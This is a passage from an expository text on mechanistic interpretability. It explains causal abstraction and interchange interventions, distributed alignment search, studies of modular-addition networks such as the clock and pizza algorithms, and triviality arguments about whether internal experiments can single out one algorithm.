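At most one of N₁ and N₂ is above zero, so they always add up to the larger number minus the smaller. N₃ is the sum of the two numbers. For 5 and 3, the output is half of 2 + 0 + 8, which is 5.

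Two algorithms might describe what this network does. The selection algorithm checks whether x₁ ≥ x₂, then outputs x₁ if so and x₂ if not. The half-sum algorithm computes the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂|, adds it to x₁ + x₂, and halves the result. Both give the right answer for every pair of numbers.

To test them, we can take (5, 3) as the base and (1, 5) as the source, and swap the two difference units, N₁ and N₂:

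| Run | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Source (1, 5) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Base with N₁ and N₂ from the source | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

In the selection algorithm, the source's comparison marks the second number as larger, so applying it to the base selects the base's second number, 3. In the half-sum algorithm, the source's difference is 4, and half of 8 + 4 is 6. The network outputs 6, as we should expect if it adds and halves. This output would be surprising if the network selected, because 6 is not one of the two numbers in the base.

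If both numbers range from 1 to 5, there are 25 inputs and 625 combinations of base and source. The half-sum algorithm matches the network on all 625. The selection algorithm matches it on only 85, or 13.6%, because it is right only when x₁ − x₂ is the same in the base and the source. Both algorithms score 100% on the 25 combinations in which the base and the source are identical.

Geiger and colleagues use this network to illustrate how to simplify a causal model, but their last step is a mistake. They first drop N₃, so that the output depends directly on the inputs, and then merge N₁ and N₂ into a single variable. Both steps are sound. They then reduce the merged variable to two values, according to which number is larger, and present the selection algorithm as the result. The swap shows that this step is wrong, since the selection algorithm predicts 3 and the network gives 6. (The printed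 test for the reduction, N₁ ≥ 0, is also wrong, because ReLU never gives a negative number and so the test is true for every input, but correcting it would not fix the step.) The reduction discards the size of the difference, which is still needed to compute the output. If they had kept the size and discarded only which number is larger, they would have arrived at the half-sum algorithm.

Choosing other units or rotating the layer first can't make the selection algorithm fit the network. The algorithm implies that a swap between two inputs with the same order, such as (5, 3) and (9, 2), doesn't change the output. Because the output is a weighted sum of the units, any direction that meets this condition for every such pair has no effect on the output. Swapping along that direction therefore can't transfer the source's choice when the order differs.

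Reading the activations alone could have misled us here. N₁ is positive exactly when the first number is larger, so the hidden layer contains the comparison that the selection algorithm needs. Researchers often look for this kind of information with a probe, a small model that learns to predict some property from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it. We learn a little more by removing units. Setting N₁ and N₂ to zero lowers the answer for (5, 3) from 5 to 4, so these units matter. But something at this point matters in both algorithms, and removing the units doesn't show what they contribute. Jonas and Kording's removal of transistors had a similar limitation.

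### Distributed alignment search

In the larger-of-two-numbers network, we knew which units to swap. In a trained network, the variable may be spread over many units, as in the tilted model. Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable rotation automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its intermediate variables, a layer of the network, and a number k of dimensions in which to look for the variable.
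2. Pick a base and a source at random. Run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its value on the source, and record the output as the target.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer. Rotate the two lists of activations, replace the first k numbers in the base's list with those from the source's list, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the network finish from there, and measure how far its output is from the target.
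5. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the output moves closer to the target. Repeat from step 2 with new inputs.

In symbols, if h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, and R is the rotation, the network continues from

h′ = R⁻¹(keep(R h_b) + take(R h_s)).

Here "take" sets everything except the first k numbers to zero, and "keep" sets the first k numbers to zero. With several variables, each gets its own block of dimensions. Only R changes, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

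The rotated dimensions are unlabeled, but the method doesn't need labels because it treats whatever state the source produces as the value that the algorithm's variable has on that source. This assignment of values can fail before anyone performs a swap. In the larger-of-two-numbers network, for example, (5, 3) and (4, 2) both set N₁ to 2 and N₂ to 0, so these two units can't represent the first number.

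*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm and then look for its variables. The search can therefore test only algorithms that someone has proposed. It also uses the algorithm's own answers as targets, so it might find a rotation that fits those particular swaps by accident. One precaution is to compute the score on swaps not used in the search, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does in its tests of algorithms for number tasks. Another is to run the same search on an untrained network.

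### A network trained on the pairs puzzle

Geiger and colleagues found the equality-gate circuit in a trained network with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Each object was a list of random numbers, and after training, the network gave the right answer even for objects that were not in its training data.

Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms that all solve the puzzle perfectly. The first is the circuit itself, with a variable for whether each pair matches. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches. The third passes on the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the final step.

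For comparison, they also looked for groups of neurons that could play the role of each variable without a rotation. They searched through blocks of neighboring neurons and also tried the grouping closest to the rotation they had found. The table gives the best scores for the first hidden layer, where guessing would score about 0.50.

| Variables in the algorithm | Rotation | Neighboring neurons | Grouping closest to the rotation |
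|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The search through neighboring neurons was not exhaustive. For the first algorithm, it missed a grouping that scored 0.73, and a better one may exist. But the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is large, and the layers are small. In the second and third layers, no rotation scored above 0.67 for any of the algorithms. We would expect this if the network has already combined the two comparisons by then, though the scores don't show it directly.

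These experiments rule out the algorithm that passes on the first object, at least for variables that a rotation can find. They couldn't rule out the one that tracks only the first pair, because it is the full circuit with one variable left out, so it is correct whenever the full circuit is. Geiger and colleagues did not test an algorithm whose only variable is the final answer. It would have scored perfectly but trivially, because swapping the entire layer makes the network give its answer to the source input.

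Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks, whose answers were no better than chance. The search could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because a large random layer has more accidental structure to exploit. A perfect score in a layer of 16 neurons is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the search, as long as the search is restricted to rotations. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with more flexible alignment maps, untrained networks scored over 80%, and the first layer no longer stood out from the others.

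A second experiment shows that a variable can be misnamed even when the score is perfect. Geiger and colleagues tested a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Negation reverses the direction of implication, so "not playing sitars" doesn't imply "not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the first sentence's differing word implies the second's, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. The algorithm scored 1.00 in the ninth of the model's twelve layers.

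The researchers then searched inside the dimensions that seemed to hold the relation between the words, and found that these could be split into two parts, one for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. The model had apparently stored "taxi" and "car" side by side rather than the fact that one implies the other. The first test could not reveal this because it always swapped both words together, which also swapped the relation between them. An algorithm that represents only the identity of the first word also scored up to 0.96 in that layer, so the results hardly ruled it out.

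The same check on the equality network gave a different result. When Geiger and colleagues looked for the first object's identity inside the dimensions for the first pair's equality, the best score was 0.51. This is better evidence that the network represents sameness itself than the original score of 1.00, because it rules out the possibility that those dimensions store the first object's identity, which the original swaps could not do.

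### Four algorithms for a price range

Both of these networks were trained for the task that researchers wanted to explain. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion weights that was typical of research models at the time. They asked it to say yes if an item's price lay between two amounts and no otherwise. If the range is $1.30 to $8.55, the answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

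Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task without error:

- **One boundary:** check whether the price is above the lower bound, and leave the rest to the final step.
- **Both boundaries:** check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and say yes if both are true.
- **Midpoint:** find the middle of the range, and say yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width.
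- **Whole range:** treat the two bounds as a single item, and pass it to the final step.

Suppose the base is a price of $2.00 with a range from $3.00 to $8.00, and the source is a price of $9.50 with a range from $4.00 to $9.00. The right answer is no in both cases. If Alpaca checks the boundaries, some part of its activations should record that the source's price is above its lower bound. Moving that part into the base run should change the answer to yes, because the base's price is already below its upper bound. If Alpaca uses midpoints, some other part should hold the source's midpoint of $6.50. Moving that part should leave the answer at no, because $2.00 is $4.50 from the midpoint and half the base's range is only $2.50. The whole-range algorithm also predicts no, because $2.00 is outside the source's range.

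Wu and colleagues ran a separate search for each algorithm. Each of Alpaca's layers represents a token by 4,096 numbers, so a rotation has about 16.8 million entries to learn. Trying every possible value of k would have taken thousands of searches, so they developed a version of the method that learns k as well. They searched at every token from the start of the price to the end of the prompt, in seven of the 32 layers, and reported the best of three attempts. They also measured how well a random rotation would do:

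| Algorithm | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca's errors limit these scores, because the algorithms always give the right answer and Alpaca's accuracy is only 0.85. Swaps can occasionally lift a score above 0.85 by putting the model in a better state than its own. The two boundary algorithms scored 0.85 or higher. The midpoint and whole-range algorithms scored less than halfway between a random rotation's score and 0.85.

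The result also held when Wu and colleagues changed the prompts. They found a rotation using the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it, unchanged, to the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The score was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. This suggests that the dimensions hold a yes-or-no check, since a record of particular prices would be unlikely to transfer. The score for both boundaries was still 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". In an untrained model of the same design, the search reached scores of up to 0.69, compared with about 0.66 for always giving the most frequent answer, but its scores fell to zero when the prompts were changed in the same ways.

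This is good evidence against the midpoint and whole-range algorithms, but it isn't conclusive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search could have missed a variable that Alpaca encodes non-linearly. The experiment also doesn't distinguish the one-boundary algorithm from the two-boundary algorithm, since the first is again the second with a variable left out. The one-boundary algorithm's slightly higher score is no reason to prefer it, because two variables are harder to align than one.

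Alpaca could also be using an algorithm that Wu and colleagues didn't test. For instance, it could work out how far the price is above the lower bound, and say yes if that distance is between zero and the width of the range. This also solves the task perfectly, but it makes a different prediction in the example above. The source's price is $5.50 above its lower bound, and the base's range is only $5.00 wide, so moving this distance into the base run should leave the answer at no. Wu and colleagues' scores don't show how well this algorithm would have done.

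### What a high score supports

A high score is evidence that the network matches this algorithm better than the rivals researchers tested, on the inputs they used and under the alignment map they found. Wu and colleagues made a stronger claim about a score of 100%, which they took to identify a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only one. Later work gives reasons for more caution about both the inputs and the map.

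The choice of inputs partly determines what an experiment tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". If the source sentence replaces one of the names with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses Mary over the random name, but not necessarily how it chooses between Mary and John. The benchmark therefore fixes the source for every base, so that different methods are tested on the same swaps. It also keeps some test sentences private, with names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

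The benchmark includes arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions as well as the sentences about names. One part compares ways of finding a given variable in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search did best, while sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative, did no better than individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection, and its training doesn't use a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search has an advantage here because it is trained to find a variable from a given algorithm, and the benchmark scores it on the same kind of swap used in that training. Still, the result shows that features learned without such guidance often fail to isolate the variables researchers care about. Because these comparisons only test methods for locating a variable, they don't rule out rival algorithms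 for the task.

A competition based on the benchmark followed later that year. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with non-linear components were substantially better at finding variables. The models may store some variables in a non-linear form, which a rotation would miss. But the untrained networks that scored over 80% did so under non-linear maps, so part of the improvement could come from the flexibility of the map. We can use a higher score to choose between these explanations only if the same method also fails on models that don't have the variable.

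Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", and add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Yet a swap can make gender appear to control the verb.

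For example, suppose the added neuron's value is −2 for masculine subjects and 2 for feminine ones, and the value along the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. With gender first, "the man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). An experimenter swaps a diagonal direction that mixes the two equally. The position along this diagonal depends on the sum of the two numbers, which is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. To give the man's run the woman's position, the swap adds 2 to both numbers, producing (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model continues with "are". An algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs would have predicted this, although the model contains no such rule.

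Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. One direction detects something about the input, another steers the output, and only the alignment map connects them. They report that distributed alignment search finds parasite features in real language models, for both agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a correct description of the model.

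In the example with the added neuron, two simple checks would expose the mistake. The first is to run the model without any swap. It still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter", which contradicts the algorithm. The second is to swap the added neuron alone, which would change nothing. The first check would not catch a parasite feature whose algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. The second requires the experimenter to separate the direction that detects from the direction that steers, and a search that reports only a rotation and a score does not identify either one.

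## At what level a discovered algorithm lies: the case of modular addition

The experiments above began with an algorithm that someone had proposed in advance. For modular addition, researchers instead trained small networks, analyzed how they worked, and found a procedure that few people would have thought to propose. They have since disagreed about whether they found one algorithm or several.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. The task suits this kind of research because its mathematics is well understood and a modulus of n allows only n² sums, few enough to check them all. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats networks trained on such tasks as the most complete demonstration of how to follow a mechanism as it forms during training.

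### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on sums modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

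From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

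   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same position. On a clock face with k = 1, the number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Step 2 gives 0.50 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbors 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

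With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbors would score 0.998, and a little noise could change the answer. Other frequencies prevent this by spreading neighbors apart. On the clock face, k = 5 puts consecutive numbers 150° apart, so 1 and 3 now score −0.87. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer gets 2, its neighbors get 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1. The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

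A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with this formula, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining variation was apparently noise. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. The formula also specifies what the five frequencies contribute, which the deletions do not.

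Nanda and colleagues then made the same deletions in the network at earlier stages of training. The five frequencies had been gaining strength well before the jump, which came only as training removed the memorized answers. The network answered the training pairs correctly almost from the start, but the way it reached those answers changed completely.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on this task by many groups have arranged the numbers in circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity. But a circle doesn't determine what the network does next. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers trained on sums modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight regardless of the input. Both had circles and perfect accuracy. The paper used the name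 "clock" for the procedure described above, and concluded that the network with constant attention used a different one, which it called the "pizza".

Step 2 of the clock multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can only add or average. The pizza therefore takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

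midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210° and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is directly opposite, at 30°, so both are on the line for 2. To find the right line, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value.

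The weakness of the pizza is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the center itself, and so is that of 0 and 6, although the sums are 2 and 6. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still produce weak scores. For a single frequency, the scores are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on the difference between a and b, and Zhong and colleagues used this to distinguish the networks. They computed the right answer's score for every pair, then divided its spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs. This ratio, which they called distance irrelevance, is low for a pizza network because pairs with the same difference have similar scores. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. A second measure, gradient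 symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each number's vector. An average weights both numbers equally, so a pizza network's symmetricity should be close to 100%. It was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

Distance irrelevance uses only the network's outputs, so the two networks are behaviorally equivalent if the output is the chosen answer, but not if it is the full list of scores. Their answers also differ when the networks are damaged. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles, the clock network still got every sum right, while the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, it got 32.8% right and failed completely at certain differences between a and b.

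Nanda's network did not use a pure pizza procedure either, according to these formulas. The clock's cosines and sines explained 93% to 98% of the variation along the matching directions in the network's neurons, while the extra factor in a pure pizza would limit that figure to about 81%. As Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced constant attention with ordinary attention, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly sharply, but some seemed to combine the two procedures.

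Researchers had a similar disagreement about other group operations, which are ways of combining elements that, like modular addition, can always be undone. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues reported that networks trained to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list, instead sort the permutations into blocks called cosets and compute which blocks contain the answer.

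### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that a single algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, underlies these findings. The theorem allows a modular sum to be split into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 together identify any number from 0 to 11. To add 8 and 6 on a clock face, one can therefore add their remainders. After division by 3 these are 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. After division by 4 they are 0 and 2, which also add to 2, so the answer is 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2 because it is the only number on both lists.

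Each list is a coset. A neuron that responds to a in proportion to cos(2π × 4a/12) gives the same response to every number in the coset 2, 5, 8, 11. But 59 and 113 are prime, so the theorem can't be used to break sums with those moduli into smaller ones. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers to which a neuron responds similarly. With a modulus of 67 and a frequency of 11, for example, the response is 1 for 0, 0.996 for 6 and 0.98 for 12, and it keeps falling over the next several steps of 6.

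In the proposed algorithm, each frequency has neurons that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer, and the network adds up their outputs. The right answer gets the highest total because it is the only number in the cosets for every frequency. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, n. McCracken and colleagues estimate that with ln n random frequencies, the right answer has a 50% chance of outscoring every other answer by about 16% of the maximum score. For a modulus of 113, ln n is 4.7, close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate depends on the chosen margin and probability, and McCracken and colleagues say it isn't clear which values are realistic. The predicted logarithmic growth is easier to test.

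They tested the account on transformers with constant and ordinary attention and on plain feed-forward networks, with one to four layers each:

- **Number of frequencies.** They varied the modulus from 3 to 4,999 for feed-forward networks and from 7 to 4,013 for transformers. In both, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm.
- **Replacing neurons.** They replaced neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves, in ten networks for each combination of training settings. Accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves that depend on a + b.
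- **Exact cosets.** They trained 5,000 networks on sums modulo 66, which has factors. All the architectures favored frequencies that give exact cosets.

The one exception to the logarithmic growth is feed-forward networks with a single hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers, which use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They also prove that the neurons respond only to approximate cosets or combinations of them, but this adds little to the discovery that the responses are sine waves because, as they acknowledge, any sine wave satisfies the theorem. In the example with a modulus of 67, the neuron responds positively to 33 of the 67 numbers, so an approximate coset can contain nearly half of them. The replacement test is better evidence, because it shows that the rest of the network works just as well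 with pure sine waves.

### Whether the result is computational or algorithmic

In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues call their result both a "consistent computational-level (in the sense of Marr's levels) solution" and a universal abstract algorithm. It can't be both in Marr's terms, because he places algorithms at a separate level from the computational one.

At the computational level, all of these networks compute (a + b) mod n, which researchers knew before they looked inside any of them. A machine that adds in the ordinary way and subtracts n from any total of n or more computes the same function without frequencies or cosets, and so does a table of all n² answers. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem belongs at the algorithmic level because it describes how certain networks reach the answer, and it does not describe how either of these alternatives does.

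The theorem could count as computational if "what" and "how" are relative, because it states a task, narrowing down the answer one frequency at a time, that the clock and the pizza each perform in their own way. But then almost any coarse description of a procedure would count as computational, including a description of bubble sort that leaves out the comparisons. The theorem also doesn't supply the "why" of Marr's computational level, which would explain why modular addition is the right function to compute. When adding hours, for example, we drop twelves because the hand of a clock returns to the same place. The estimate of how many frequencies are needed explains why several work better than one, which is a reason to prefer a method.

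### One algorithm or two

Zhong and colleagues regard the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, because one multiplies and the other takes absolute values, and the two perform poorly on different inputs. McCracken and colleagues treat them as two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a web of connected points by visiting the nearest ones first, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

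An interchange intervention on idealized versions of the clock and the pizza makes the disagreement more precise. With a modulus of 7 and frequencies 1 and 2, both give the right answer to every sum. The base input is 0 + 0, and the intervention replaces only the frequency-1 part with its state from a source input. Two possible sources are 1 + 1 and 6 + 3, which both equal 2 modulo 7.

| Procedure | Source | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Answer |
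|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 + 1 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Clock | 6 + 3 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Pizza | 1 + 1 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Pizza | 6 + 3 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0 |

All other answers score lower. In the clock algorithm, the frequency-1 part depends only on the sum, so the two sources have the same effect. In the pizza algorithm, 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the center and contributes only weakly to the scores.

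So no single causal model with a variable for the frequency-1 part can be an exact abstraction of both procedures. The clock is in the same state after 1 + 1 as after 6 + 3, so the variable would need the same value for both sources. The model would then predict the same answer after both swaps, which is wrong for the pizza. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem avoids this problem because it is a template that many causal models fit. It doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses or how strongly each one affects the answer. Causal abstraction can test the template only after someone has filled in those details for a particular network.

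Trained networks may differ less than the idealized procedures do. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by frequency and examined their inputs, including those in the two networks published by Zhong and colleagues. These inputs would form a ring in a pure clock, but in both networks they formed a filled disc, as midpoints do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock does not occur naturally and that both kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm.

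How similar the networks look depends on what one measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. Measured by which inputs each neuron responds to most, the distance between transformers with constant and ordinary attention was only 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the two most dissimilar designs. Measured by gradient symmetricity, the distance between the transformers was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the same two designs. This is a substantial difference, although neither of Zhong's measures always separates the two kinds of transformer. They also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry an extra term like the clock's. These networks therefore seem to be mixtures, which would fit the figures from Nanda's network.

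A third view is that two networks run the same algorithm only relative to a chosen level of detail. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use the term "interpretation", which depends on a level of abstraction, because they found that a notion of "algorithm" without one leads to absurd results. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. They then made 100 transformers for each procedure and scored how hard it was to distinguish two sets of transformers by their internal representations. Sets that used the same procedure scored high. Sets that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and sorting sets compared with counting sets averaged 0.01. The scores measure degrees of similarity, but not how similar two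 procedures must be to count as one.

This third view is the most accurate, and it leaves less to choice than it might seem to. Interventions can show that an idealized pizza does not implement the clock, regardless of what the two procedures are called. But which of several accurate models should be called "the algorithm" depends on what one wants to explain, and interventions don't settle that. Predicting which sums will fail when a network loses some of its circles requires knowing whether it works like a clock or a pizza, while the template is enough to explain why a modulus of 113 needs only a handful of frequencies.

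Marr's example of the child and the cash register has the same ambiguity. The child carries when a column reaches ten, while a register that works in binary carries when a column reaches two. Both add from right to left and carry, so whether they use the same algorithm depends on whether a description of the algorithm has to specify the digits.

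## Whether internal experiments single out one algorithm

The swap that distinguished the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm worked because we knew which part of each algorithm to replace. In a trained network, researchers have to find that part with an alignment map. If any map is allowed, experiments inside the network can become unable to rule out algorithms. Philosophers encountered the same problem with much simpler objects.

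### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost any object performs any computation if we are free to group its states together and decide what they stand for. Suppose a traffic light cycles through red, green and yellow, and a rock warms from 10 to 15 degrees, one degree per minute. Let "red" mean 10 or 13 degrees, "green" 11 or 14, and "yellow" 12 or 15. The rock then goes through two complete cycles in the right order. We could do the same with any series of states and any object that keeps changing. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the countless moving molecules in a wall must include some pattern that matches the steps of a word processor. If mappings like these are enough for an object to run an algorithm, the claim that a brain runs a certain algorithm is empty, because the wall runs it too.

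As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, these arguments relied on models of computation whose states have no parts, and they placed few requirements on the mapping. David Chalmers responded in 1996 with a model in which each state is a list of values. The state of an adding machine, for instance, might list four input digits and a carry, giving 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 possible states. Chalmers required each item on the list to correspond to its own part of the object. The object must also be disposed to move from every possible state to the correct next one, including from states it never enters. A rock whose states someone labels after the fact meets almost none of these requirements.

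Philosophers generally assumed that causal and counterfactual requirements of this kind would block the triviality arguments. Geiger, Harding and Icard proposed abstraction-under-translation with a similar aim, but noted that it depends on a suitable class of translations.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues showed how much depends on that qualification. They proved that if any reversible map is allowed within each layer, a network implements every algorithm that solves its task, given five assumptions:

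- One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have a unit of its own, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
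- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is, in effect, that each layer can be run backwards on the activations that inputs produce. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if rounding error is ignored. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, although other researchers have found that this rarely happens in practice.

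The network that outputs the larger of two numbers shows how the proof works. Its output is half the total of its three hidden units. The selection algorithm, which checks which number is larger and passes it on, failed most swaps on this network, and no rotation could make it fit. For numbers from 1 to 5, an unrestricted map can make it match all 625 swaps:

1. Number the 25 possible inputs from 1 to 25, so that (1, 5) is number 5 and (5, 3) is number 23. Give the hidden layer three new coordinates and, for each input, set all three to the input's number. Any one coordinate now identifies the input, so it also determines which of the two numbers is larger. Let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's comparison.
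2. Swap the first coordinate of (1, 5) into a run on (5, 3). The result is (5, 23, 23), a combination that no input produces, so we are still free to decide which activations it represents. The selection algorithm predicts an output of 3. We therefore choose activations that give 3, such as 0.1, 0 and 5.9.
3. Do the same for the other 599 combinations of different inputs, choosing new activations each time. We can't run out, because infinitely many settings of the three units lead to any given output.

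| Run | New coordinates | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 3) | 23, 23, 23 | 2, 0, 8 | 5 |
| Source (1, 5) | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 4, 6 | 5 |
| Base with first coordinate from source | 5, 23, 23 | 0.1, 0, 5.9 | 3 |

The same trick works for a contrived algorithm. Let V be 1 if the first number is odd and 0 if it is even. The algorithm adds V to the larger number, then subtracts 1 if the first number is odd. In an ordinary run these two steps cancel, so the answer is right. Swapping V can shift the answer by one, and we can choose activations to match that too.

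Sutter and colleagues extend the construction to several layers by using a spare coordinate in each layer to carry the information that later variables need. Countably many inputs produce only countably many activations and combinations of them, but uncountably many settings lead to any one answer, so an unused setting is always available. The map can't change what the network does in runs without a swap, so for those the construction relies on the assumption that the network solves the task.

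### Why this is stronger than Putnam's argument

The labels on the warming rock described one series of events, whereas the map in the theorem covers every swap between every pair of inputs and gives each variable its own coordinate. An experimenter who changes one of these coordinates in the real network gets the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore meets the kind of causal and counterfactual conditions that were supposed to separate real computers from rocks.

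The theorem applies only to interventions that use values produced by actual inputs or by earlier swaps, but these are the interventions researchers normally perform. Chalmers could also object that the first coordinate isn't part of the network, since it is only a number we assigned to each pattern of activations. That seems right, but the rotated variables in the tilted model weren't individual units either. Anyone who accepts the rotation and rejects the numbering needs a principle that distinguishes them, and causal abstraction alone doesn't provide one.

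Experiments can still reject some algorithms under unrestricted maps if a network discards information. In the hand-built network for the pairs puzzle, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set every hidden unit to 0. Consider an algorithm that passes on the identity of the first object. Copying that identity from the first input into a run on (0, 1, 0, 0) should leave the answer at "no", while copying it from the second should change the answer to "yes". No map can produce both results, because the two inputs give identical activations. This network violates the theorem's second assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

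### Perfect scores in untrained networks

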